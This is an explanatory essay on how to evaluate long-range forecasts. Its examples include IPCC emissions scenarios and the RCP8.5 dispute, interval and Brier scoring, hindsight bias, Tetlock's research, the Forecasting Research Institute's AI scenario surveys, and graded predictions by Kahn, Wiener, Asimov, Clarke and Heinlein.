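A result at the 17th percentile is also fairly weak evidence of bias by itself. If the scenarios were a fair sample of possible futures, an outcome would land at least that far from the middle, in either direction, about a third of the time. The finding on income is stronger, because income in every region grew more slowly than in any no-policy SSP scenario. But the regions are not independent tests, since a global recession affects many of them at once.

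Climate policy can't be the main reason the no-policy scenarios came out too high. Some governments did adopt climate policies, and any overestimate this caused would be an error in the scenarios' assumptions, not in the models. But climate policy should mainly reduce energy use and the carbon in each unit of energy, and the largest error was in income.

The choice of years matters as well. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* (2020), divided the record into periods of faster and slower growth. Their figures show what would happen to an imaginary scenario in which emissions grow by a steady 1.7% a year:

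| Years graded | Actual growth per year | Verdict on the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6% | 1.1 points too high |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6% | 0.9 points too low |
| 2013–2018 | 0.8% | 0.9 points too high |
| 1990–2018 | 1.7% | Correct |

The older sets have been tested over a boom and two slowdowns, which roughly cancelled out. The SSPs have had less time for such swings to cancel out. To check whether the 2008–2009 recession explained their result, Burgess and colleagues removed those two years. This nearly eliminated the income error for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but made little difference in most other regions, where events such as the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis had slowed growth at other times.

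Finally, a set can pass on one variable and fail on another. IS92 passed on emissions, but its scenarios had non-fossil energy growing by 2.8–4.9% a year, and it actually grew by 1.7%. Most scenarios also had emissions growing too fast in OECD countries and too slowly elsewhere, and these errors partly cancelled in the global total. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can match the global figure without correctly representing the changes that produced it. The grade can also depend on the unit of measurement. World economic growth from 1990 to 2018 was 2.8% a year at market exchange rates, but 3.4% if one adjusts for what money buys in each country.

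### How the verdict changed with the date

Critics have called the IPCC's scenarios too high, then too low, then too high again. In 2003 the economist David Henderson and the statistician Ian Castles argued that SRES exaggerated future growth in poor countries because its modellers compared incomes at market exchange rates. This makes poor countries look poorer than they are, so they seem to need more growth to catch up. Later research found that the choice of exchange rate made little difference to projected emissions.

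By then emissions were rising fast, largely because of growth in Asia. In 2007 Michael Raupach and others reported that emissions were growing faster than in most of the fossil-fuel-intensive SRES scenarios. They attributed this to one term of the Kaya identity, energy per unit of income, which had stopped falling. As late as 2013 other researchers were asking whether the top of the RCP range was too low. The rapid growth ended at about that time, and by 2020 critics were again saying that scenarios were too high.

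Each group of critics described recent data correctly, and if they were wrong, it was because they expected the latest trend to last. Pedersen and colleagues use this history to argue against naming a best guess, which would probably have been IS92a during the 1990s and could have been RCP8.5 between 2007 and 2013. Their argument is good against naming a single path but weaker against giving probabilities, since a forecaster who knew this history could have given a wide range with a stated chance of being wrong.

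### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5, published in 2011, had emissions close to the 90th percentile of scenarios in the literature. Its developers presented it as the highest of three possible no-policy paths, with RCP6.0 in the middle and RCP4.5 at the bottom. Many researchers instead used it as "business as usual". Others avoided the phrase but still used RCP8.5 as the reference case, as in the US National Climate Assessment of 2018. Comparing it with a low scenario then made the whole difference in damage look like the benefit of climate policy.

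In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that fossil-fuel emissions had already fallen below RCP8.5 and that the International Energy Agency's projections implied the gap would widen. They recommended RCP4.5 or RCP6.0, with roughly 3°C of warming by 2100, as a more realistic reference. They also wanted researchers to attach probabilities to scenarios, which revived the argument of 2001. The DMDU Society, which promotes methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, answered in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) that decision-makers should look for actions that make sense across many scenarios and leave room to change course. Its reply repeats much of what Lempert and colleagues had argued.

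Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and others defended RCP8.5 with a different variable, total emissions since 2005. They found that this total was very close to that of RCP8.5 and projected that RCP8.5 would remain the closest of the RCPs until 2050. Burgess and colleagues replied that this projection depends on emissions from land use being substantially higher than in any of the SSPs, which makes up for lower emissions from fossil fuels.

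A more basic weakness of comparing past totals is that it barely separates one scenario from another. If two scenarios start at the same level and their emissions grow by 1% and 2% a year, their annual emissions differ by 16% after 15 years, but their running totals differ by only about 8%. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that the world emitted 168 GtC between 2005 and 2020. That was close to the total in RCP8.5, but also to the totals in IS92a and in A1FI, the most fossil-intensive SRES scenario. Scenarios like IS92a end the century at about 20 GtC a year, and those like A1FI at 30 to 35, so matching the past total is almost no evidence of which future is coming. The growth rate was more informative for a decision in 2020, although people had drawn wrong conclusions from it before too.

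Growth has stayed slow since then. The Global Carbon Project, which compiles the standard emissions statistics, estimated that fossil emissions in 2025 were 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 10.4 GtC. That implies average growth of roughly 0.6% a year since 2018, including the pandemic fall and rebound.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and a large team published new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling (CMIP7), which will feed into an IPCC report due in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The team judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. The highest new scenario is therefore lower than before. The low end of the range has also risen, and even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming under 1.5°C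 throughout the century, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) recount that the US president responded by saying the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. This treats RCP8.5 as a forecast, when it was a high-end case. Emissions that have become implausible by 2026 may have been a reasonable upper limit in 2011, before solar power became cheap and growth slowed. The criticism does apply to anyone who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. Even under a lower emissions scenario, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about how the climate will respond, according to the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling.

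### Why coverage is a weak test

Anyone can pass a coverage test by making the range wide enough. The IS92 scenarios for 2100 run from 4.6 to 35.8 GtC a year, a nearly eightfold difference. SA90 had no high-emission scenario and failed the test, but only narrowly. Its highest scenario had emissions growing by 1.7% a year between 1985 and 2020, and the actual rate was 1.8%. The test doesn't account for how close SA90 came or how wide the IS92 range is.

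Revising the range also makes the test easier to pass. Pedersen and colleagues found that the bottom of the range rose from one set to the next. Each new set starts from recent data, so a grader who always uses the latest one will find emissions inside the range. A fair test uses each range as first published.

Coverage is more useful to someone choosing a policy that has to work in every scenario, as Lempert and colleagues recommend. That person mainly needs the range to include what happens. But planning for a range that is too wide can waste money, for example on a sea wall built for a flood that was never likely.

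The interval score accounts for both problems. It starts with the width of the range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

Score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will fall outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 20 points to the score. For a 50% range, α is 0.5 and each unit adds 4. Lower scores are better.

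Suppose one scenario set has emissions between 8 and 12 GtC in some future year, and another has them between 9 and 10.5:

| Outcome and confidence level | Range 8–12 | Range 9–10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GtC, any level | 4 | 1.5 |
| 11 GtC, 50% | 4 | 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 11 GtC, 90% | 4 | 1.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 11.5 |

If the outcome is 10 GtC, both sets pass the coverage test, but the narrower one scores better. If it is 11 GtC, only the wider set passes, yet the narrower one still scores better if both are treated as 50% ranges. The two tie if treated as 60% ranges, and the wider set scores much better if they are treated as 90% ranges.

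The penalty is designed to reward honesty. Raising the top of a 90% range by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the score for the extra width. If the outcome is above the new top, the change also reduces the penalty by 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. The two effects balance on average when there is a 5% chance of such an outcome, so forecasters do best by setting the top where they see a 5% chance of a higher outcome, and the bottom where they see a 5% chance of a lower one.

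SRES never stated a confidence level, so a grader has to impute one, as with the probability of a single claim. The example shows that this choice can decide the winner. The published 5th and 95th percentiles describe the spread of scenarios in the literature, and SRES specifically warned against reading them as a 90% range. The COVID-19 modellers, by contrast, had stated a confidence level, so graders could show that the modellers' range was too narrow.

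### Attempts to attach likelihoods

Some researchers attached the likelihoods that the IPCC had refused to give. In 2001 John Reilly and others estimated a 90% range of 1.1–4.5°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper used different methods and got 1.7–4.9°C. Both ranges end well below the 5.8°C at the top of the IPCC's range, so both groups thought the most extreme warming unlikely. But Wigley and Raper's result depends on counting every scenario equally, and the SRES writers had not chosen their scenarios to be a fair sample.

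These two ranges, unlike the IPCC's, will be easy to grade in 2100. If warming is 3°C, Reilly's range will score 3.4 and Wigley and Raper's 3.2, a trivial difference. If it is 4.7°C, Reilly's will score 3.4 + 20 × 0.2 = 7.4 and Wigley and Raper's will still score 3.2. If it is 1.5°C, Reilly's will still score 3.4 and Wigley and Raper's will score 7.2. The IPCC's range of 1.4–5.8°C would contain all three outcomes and score 4.4 each time, but nobody could say how heavily to penalise it for an outcome of 6°C.

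More recent work has attached likelihoods to one factor in the Kaya identity, income per person. Burgess and colleagues calculated how fast income would have to grow to catch up with the no-policy scenarios. If growth fell short by 1 percentage point a year between 2005 and 2020, income would have to grow 0.75 points a year faster than the scenarios assume to catch up by 2040 (15 ÷ 20), or about 0.19 points faster to catch up by 2100 (15 ÷ 80). They then compared the required rates with macroeconomists' own growth forecasts, including the 10th and 90th percentiles, from a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and others.

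Income looked unlikely to catch up by 2040, especially outside the OECD and Asia, where that would require growth at or above the extreme top of the economists' range. It could catch up by 2100, and some of the economists' higher growth rates would take it past the highest scenario. Burgess and colleagues still thought the highest-emissions scenarios implausible, because they also assume a huge expansion of coal. In the most extreme ones, coal use per person grows several-fold by 2100, while the International Energy Agency expected it to fall even under existing policies.

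## Experiments on how people judge stories about the future

A grader who supplies missing probabilities has to estimate how likely a scenario's claims seemed when it was written, while knowing what happened. Psychologists have shown that people do this badly. Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable, and adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely.

### Knowing the outcome

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports the experiments that established hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received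 a false report.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people rated an outcome more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. One group of students rated the relevance of a statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.8 if they had read of a British victory and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. A grader who picks out a scenario's "central" claims after the event could make the same mistake.

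Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, the effect was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

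Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants. The evidence for hindsight bias extends well beyond these experiments. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect. But Fischhoff's figures aren't reliable enough for graders to use as a standard correction.

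Even so, an effect of that size could reverse a grade. Take the invented Text B, which had four hits and six misses on claims that contemporaries thought 20% likely. Suppose hindsight doubles the odds of whatever happened. The grader now thinks the four hits were 33% likely and the six misses only 11% likely. The expected number of hits is still two, because the changes happen to cancel, so B stays two hits above the baseline. The log score doesn't survive as well. If the grader reads B's author as 40% confident in every claim, the score falls from +1.0 to −1.6:

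4 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.33) + 6 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.89) = 0.7 − 2.4 ≈ −1.6

In hindsight, correct predictions look easier than they were and wrong ones look more foolish, so a text that was better than the consensus appears worse.

### Why detail is persuasive

Adding an event to a story cannot raise the chance that the whole story comes true, but it often makes the story more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

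Professionals made a similar mistake about the future. At a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

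Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. This also means the experiment can't show whether the longer version seemed too likely or the shorter one not likely enough. The analysts who read the shorter version may not have thought of a reason for a break in relations, whereas the longer version gave an invasion as a reason. Some who read the longer version may have estimated how likely a break would be if an invasion happened, rather than how likely both events were. Whichever explanation is right, a grader who judges the difficulty of a whole paragraph can get a very different answer from one who judges each claim in it.

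Wording can reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. It is harder to reword scenarios this way, because a year such as 1983 happens only once and there is no group of cases to count.

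### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Scenario planners often hope that imagining several futures will correct overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in his research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which 284 experts made forecasts about politics and economics over many years. In one exercise, experts judged whether Canada would hold together or Quebec would secede. They then considered more specific paths to each outcome and judged how likely each path was.

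The specific paths seemed so plausible that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada a 75% chance of staying united and a 25% chance of breaking up. She then imagines three separate routes to a break-up and gives each a 15% chance, but lowers the chance of unity only to 70%, so her total is 115%. Dividing each number by 1.15 brings the total back to 100%, but the probability of a break-up has risen from 25% to 39% even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

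The exercise affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they were also better at imagining how unlikely things might happen. This is a problem for the claim that scenarios improve judgment. It matters less to planners who only want people to notice a neglected possibility, since someone who had never considered a break-up may well have started with too low a probability.

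The lesson for graders is to fix the list of possible outcomes before estimating how likely each one was. A scenario usually describes one path in detail and leaves the alternatives vague, which makes that path seem more likely. A grader who then writes out five alternatives in equal detail may underestimate the original path's likelihood.

### Defences after a miss

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained forecasts that had failed. He found seven common defences. The examples below imagine an author who predicted that a government would fall by 2020:

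| Defence | What the author might say | When a grader should accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed foreign aid would stop" | The original text stated the condition |
| An outside shock | "A war rallied people behind the government" | The shock was outside what the author set out to predict |
| It almost happened | "The coup failed by an hour" | Records from the time show how close it came |
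| Right but early | "It will fall by 2025" | Only as partial credit, or as a new forecast |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to warn people" | The author said beforehand that a false alarm was the lesser error |
| Unlikely things happen | "I never said it was certain" | The text gave odds, and the author's other forecasts bear them out |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody could have known" | The author also declines credit for hits |

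Any of these can be true, but people use them selectively. Tetlock observed that experts often said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but seldom said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded. A grader who gives partial credit for near misses should therefore look just as hard for hits that nearly failed.

Graders should be careful with "right but early" because it can postpone a verdict indefinitely. If an author predicted something for 2030 and it happens in 2033, the date was three years off, but the forecast may still have been much better than a rival's prediction of 2050. If it hasn't happened by 2033, nobody yet knows whether the author was early or wrong. The grader should record a miss and the new date. Authors have a stronger case for "right but early" if they said from the start that the order of events mattered more than the dates. Donella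 Meadows and her colleagues did this when they said they cared only about general patterns of behaviour.

Tetlock checked whether such defences kept experts from learning. Before an outcome was known, he asked experts how confident they were in their view of the underlying situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives the confidence they should have once the outcome is known.

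Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her theory. She thinks a government has a 90% chance of falling if the theory is right and a 30% chance if a rival theory is right. If the government survives, her confidence should drop to 36%:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 ÷ 0.22 = 36%

If it falls, her confidence should rise to 92%. When Tetlock returned to the experts, those whose forecasts had failed had lowered their confidence much less than their own earlier answers implied they should. Hedgehogs were especially reluctant to change their minds. Some of this could be reasonable, because an expert may have learned in the meantime about a shock that neither theory covered. But experts who reasoned honestly would sometimes count such shocks against their successful forecasts too, and these experts hardly ever did.

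Scenario authors could make the same commitment in one sentence that says which events would make them give up their view, and how much of it. Without that commitment, a grader can judge whether an author's defence is true but not whether the author would have offered it after a success.

### What "likely" means

Before grading a claim, a grader has to decide what it means, and even experts disagree about that. In 1951 an American intelligence report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

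Publishing definitions of probability words helps less than one might expect. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave people sentences from an IPCC report, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers tended to interpret these words as probabilities much closer to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the definitions when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

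These differences can decide a grade. Suppose a scenario calls ten things "likely" and five of them happen. A grader who takes "likely" to mean 60% gets a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as assigning 50% to everything. One who takes it to mean 85% gets 0.37, a much worse score. It makes sense to calculate the score for both readings and report the range.

"May" and "can" are harder to grade, because a statement that something may happen isn't wrong if it doesn't. In *Can > will*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková (2013) found that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, but that readers often think such an outcome is fairly probable. An author can therefore lead readers to expect something without predicting it. A strict grader would exclude "may" statements from the hit rate, because counting only the ones that come true would give the author credit without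 risk, and counting the rest as misses would treat them as predictions the author never made.

A story may describe a future event without any word of probability ("In March the company releases a new model"), and its author may think the event anywhere from 10% to 90% likely. Graders should print the original sentence beside each claim they take from it, so that others can dispute how the claim is worded.

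### Several graders instead of one

Averaging estimates from a panel of graders reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If five graders each make independent errors of about 10 points when estimating a probability, the error in their average is about 10 ÷ √5, or 4.5 points. If hindsight raises all five estimates by 10 points, it raises the average by 10 points too. Graders who discuss a case before answering lose some of the benefit of averaging, because their errors are no longer independent. Disagreement among graders is also worth publishing, as it was when several people graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions and reached different verdicts.

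Hiding information from graders can reduce errors that remain after their grades are averaged. The graders who interpret a claim shouldn't know whether it came true. Paul Lehner and his colleagues did roughly this with intelligence reports. The graders who decide whether the claim came true shouldn't know who wrote it, since a famous author's admirers and critics may each interpret the evidence to suit their opinion of the author. To hide authorship, an organiser can rewrite the claims in neutral language and mix them with claims from rival texts. This works poorly for well-known scenarios, which many graders will recognise. It is also difficult to find competent graders who don't know what happened over the last ten years.

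The cleanest solution is to collect judgments of likelihood before the outcome exists.

### LEAP's vote on three AI scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group that Tetlock helped found, is doing this for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys alongside members of the public and "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys suffer from framing effects, anchoring and biased selection, and that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

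In summer 2025, LEAP gave its panel three written scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. They cover research, software, creative work, everyday tasks and robots, and describe what AI can do rather than how widely people use it. On software, for example:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance jobs of up to five days.
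- In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it.

The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to resolve the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar group of experts, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" On average, the experts predicted that 28% of panelists would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. Members of the public expected slightly more panelists to choose rapid, at 26%.

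The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panelist, certain that progress will be moderate, would give the same answer if he expected 24% of the panel to choose "rapid".

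After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the report, but readers still can't tell which question each panelist had in mind while answering.

Later surveys asked about probability directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of scenarios with a separate sample, and the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. The LEAP panel answered a shortened version of that survey in February 2026. Its median expert gave 24% to slow, 50% to moderate and 20% to rapid, while the median expert in the separate sample gave 10% to rapid. LEAP's median answer to the earlier question about votes had also been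 20% for rapid. The two answers would match if many panelists had treated the questions as the same, though their opinions could also have changed in the meantime.

Another objection, made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), is that the slow scenario is already very ambitious. For instance, it has robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose "none of these", and making this scenario the lowest option might anchor them to fast progress. One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This clarifies what a vote means but doesn't address anchoring, which the institute could test by giving some panelists a slower scenario as the lowest option.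 The critic also cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The LEAP researcher thought this showed a special difficulty with very small probabilities, which seems right, but it is still a reason for caution when imputing a probability to an extreme claim.

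### What the vote can show

One large advantage of the vote over most retrospective grading is that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the result, because the institute fixed the texts, the question, the date and the make-up of the panel more than five years in advance. The vote also suits scenarios whose parts come true at different times, where a list of hits and misses might depend on how the grader divided up the story.

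But a vote only ranks the scenarios and doesn't measure how far each was from what happened. Suppose the three scenarios stood at 10, 20 and 40 on some scale of progress. A world at 2 and a world at 14 would both be closest to the slow scenario, although the first would fall far short of it and the second would have passed it. The result also depends on how panelists weigh different abilities. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. Suppose that by 2030 AI has made major discoveries on its own but household robots are still clumsy. Panelists would have to decide for themselves how much the robots count against the discoveries, because the question gives no weights.

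More specific questions avoid some of this. In the same set of surveys, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famously hard problems in mathematics. A grader can score that forecast without deciding what kind of world it belongs to, although the rules still require the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, to recognise the solution.

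The panel has since used votes in a clearer way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the probability that more than half of panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as commercially available AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Because a majority either will or won't agree, the answer is a probability. It is still a forecast of what experts will say, and they could agree too late or too soon.

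The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To grade either forecast, someone must first decide which scenario happened. If the panel splits evenly between moderate and rapid progress in December 2030, it will be unclear whether the rapid-progress forecast should be graded at all.

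## Counting hits in long-range technology predictions

Nobody recorded votes or odds on most old predictions when they were new, so graders usually list the claims in the text and count how many came true. Graders who did this for well-known futurists and science fiction writers reported hit rates from 3% to nearly 50%, and part of that gap comes from the graders' own choices.

### From a text to a hit rate

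A grader extracts the claims from a text, rewords them so they can be checked, gives each a date, grades them and adds up the results, using judgment at every step.

Even deciding what counts as a claim is difficult. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the technology predictions in a single newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. It listed between 6 and 17, depending on the run. A later model, o1, listed between 12 and 17, and human readers had found 14. Spicer suspects the model sometimes merged claims that people had listed separately, such as a space station and a return to the Moon.

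How a grader rewords a prediction can decide its grade before anyone looks at the evidence. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" by 2000. This is almost certain to be true if a grader rewords it as "someone will invent a new form of exercise", but probably false if the grader rewords it as "most adults will exercise in a way unknown in 1967".

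Many predictions also lack a date. Suppose an author's dated predictions have an average horizon of 40 years, and the grader applies that average to an undated claim from 1960. The deadline is then 2000, so a technology that arrived in 2008 counts as a miss. With an average of 50 years, it would count as a hit. The date also affects how hard the claim was to get right. Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate.

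The grader then has to compare the claim with the world. Robert Heinlein, another science fiction writer, predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The research consultancy Arb Research first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes, and Arb agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous". The reader still thought it was a clear miss, so the claim received all three possible grades.

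Spicer's model and Arb gave the same grade to seven of the ten claims that both found in the Asimov article. But Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its grades closer to Arb's, so two independent graders might well agree less often.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's fitness prediction was one of a hundred technical innovations that they listed in *The Year 2000* as very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the whole list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, they used a five-point scale:

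1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A prediction counted as right if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

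The averaging rule mixes up whether something happened with how impressive it was to predict. If seven experts answer "okay" and one answers "not yet", the average is 2.125, so the prediction fails even though seven of the eight think it came true. If four answer "bingo" and four answer "not yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such grades is technically improper but doubts it changed the overall result much.

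A second grading supports him. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred predictions alone, trying to be strict, and judged that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% were close. A more generous grader could have counted both groups and reported 74%.

Albright divided the predictions into nine fields and found that about 80% were right in computers and communication, while no more than 50% were right in any other field. He suggests that forecasters look for technologies with sustained trends, in which falling costs and growing capabilities encourage further innovation. This is plausible, but the predictions about computers may also have been easier. Businesses already used computers in 1967, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation. To separate these explanations, a grader would need to know how likely each prediction seemed to experts at the time,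 but Muehlhauser points out that no such baseline exists.

Kahn and Wiener left some evidence of how confident they were. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If the hundred innovations were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83%.

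Assigning 90% to every prediction gives a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%, but the score is then 0.29, still worse than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener said that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that seems inconsistent with a list of innovations headed "very likely". They were overconfident on either reading, though this doesn't show that their choice of innovations was poor.

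### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to grade predictions by Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up and used the names he found.

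Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored their novels and stories. The researchers searched the files for predictions, dropped those that had nothing to do with technology, and hired contractors to help grade the rest. For an undated prediction, Arb filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Each claim received 2 points for correctness if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. It also received a difficulty from 1 to 5:

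1. Common knowledge at the time
2. What most experts expected
3. Uncertain, but in line with existing trends
4. Beyond what the trends suggested, or unusually specific
5. "Prescient", with no trend to support it

Karnofsky reported the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left ambiguous claims and near misses out of his hit rates, but the published counts also allow a stricter version that treats them as misses:

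| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate | Right among claims of difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

The last column also omits near misses, which matters most in the smallest groups. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about what technology could do, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous or near misses. His hit rate is 83% if the grader ignores those four and 50% if the grader counts them as wrong.

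Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions seemed to him less obvious than Clarke's. But Clarke had the higher hit rate on the claims Arb graded as difficult. Karnofsky disagreed with some of those grades. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Arb lowered the difficulty of this claim to 3, but Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that still had a 4. He and Arb agreed that Heinlein did badly. Some of Heinlein's hits were very safe, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time.

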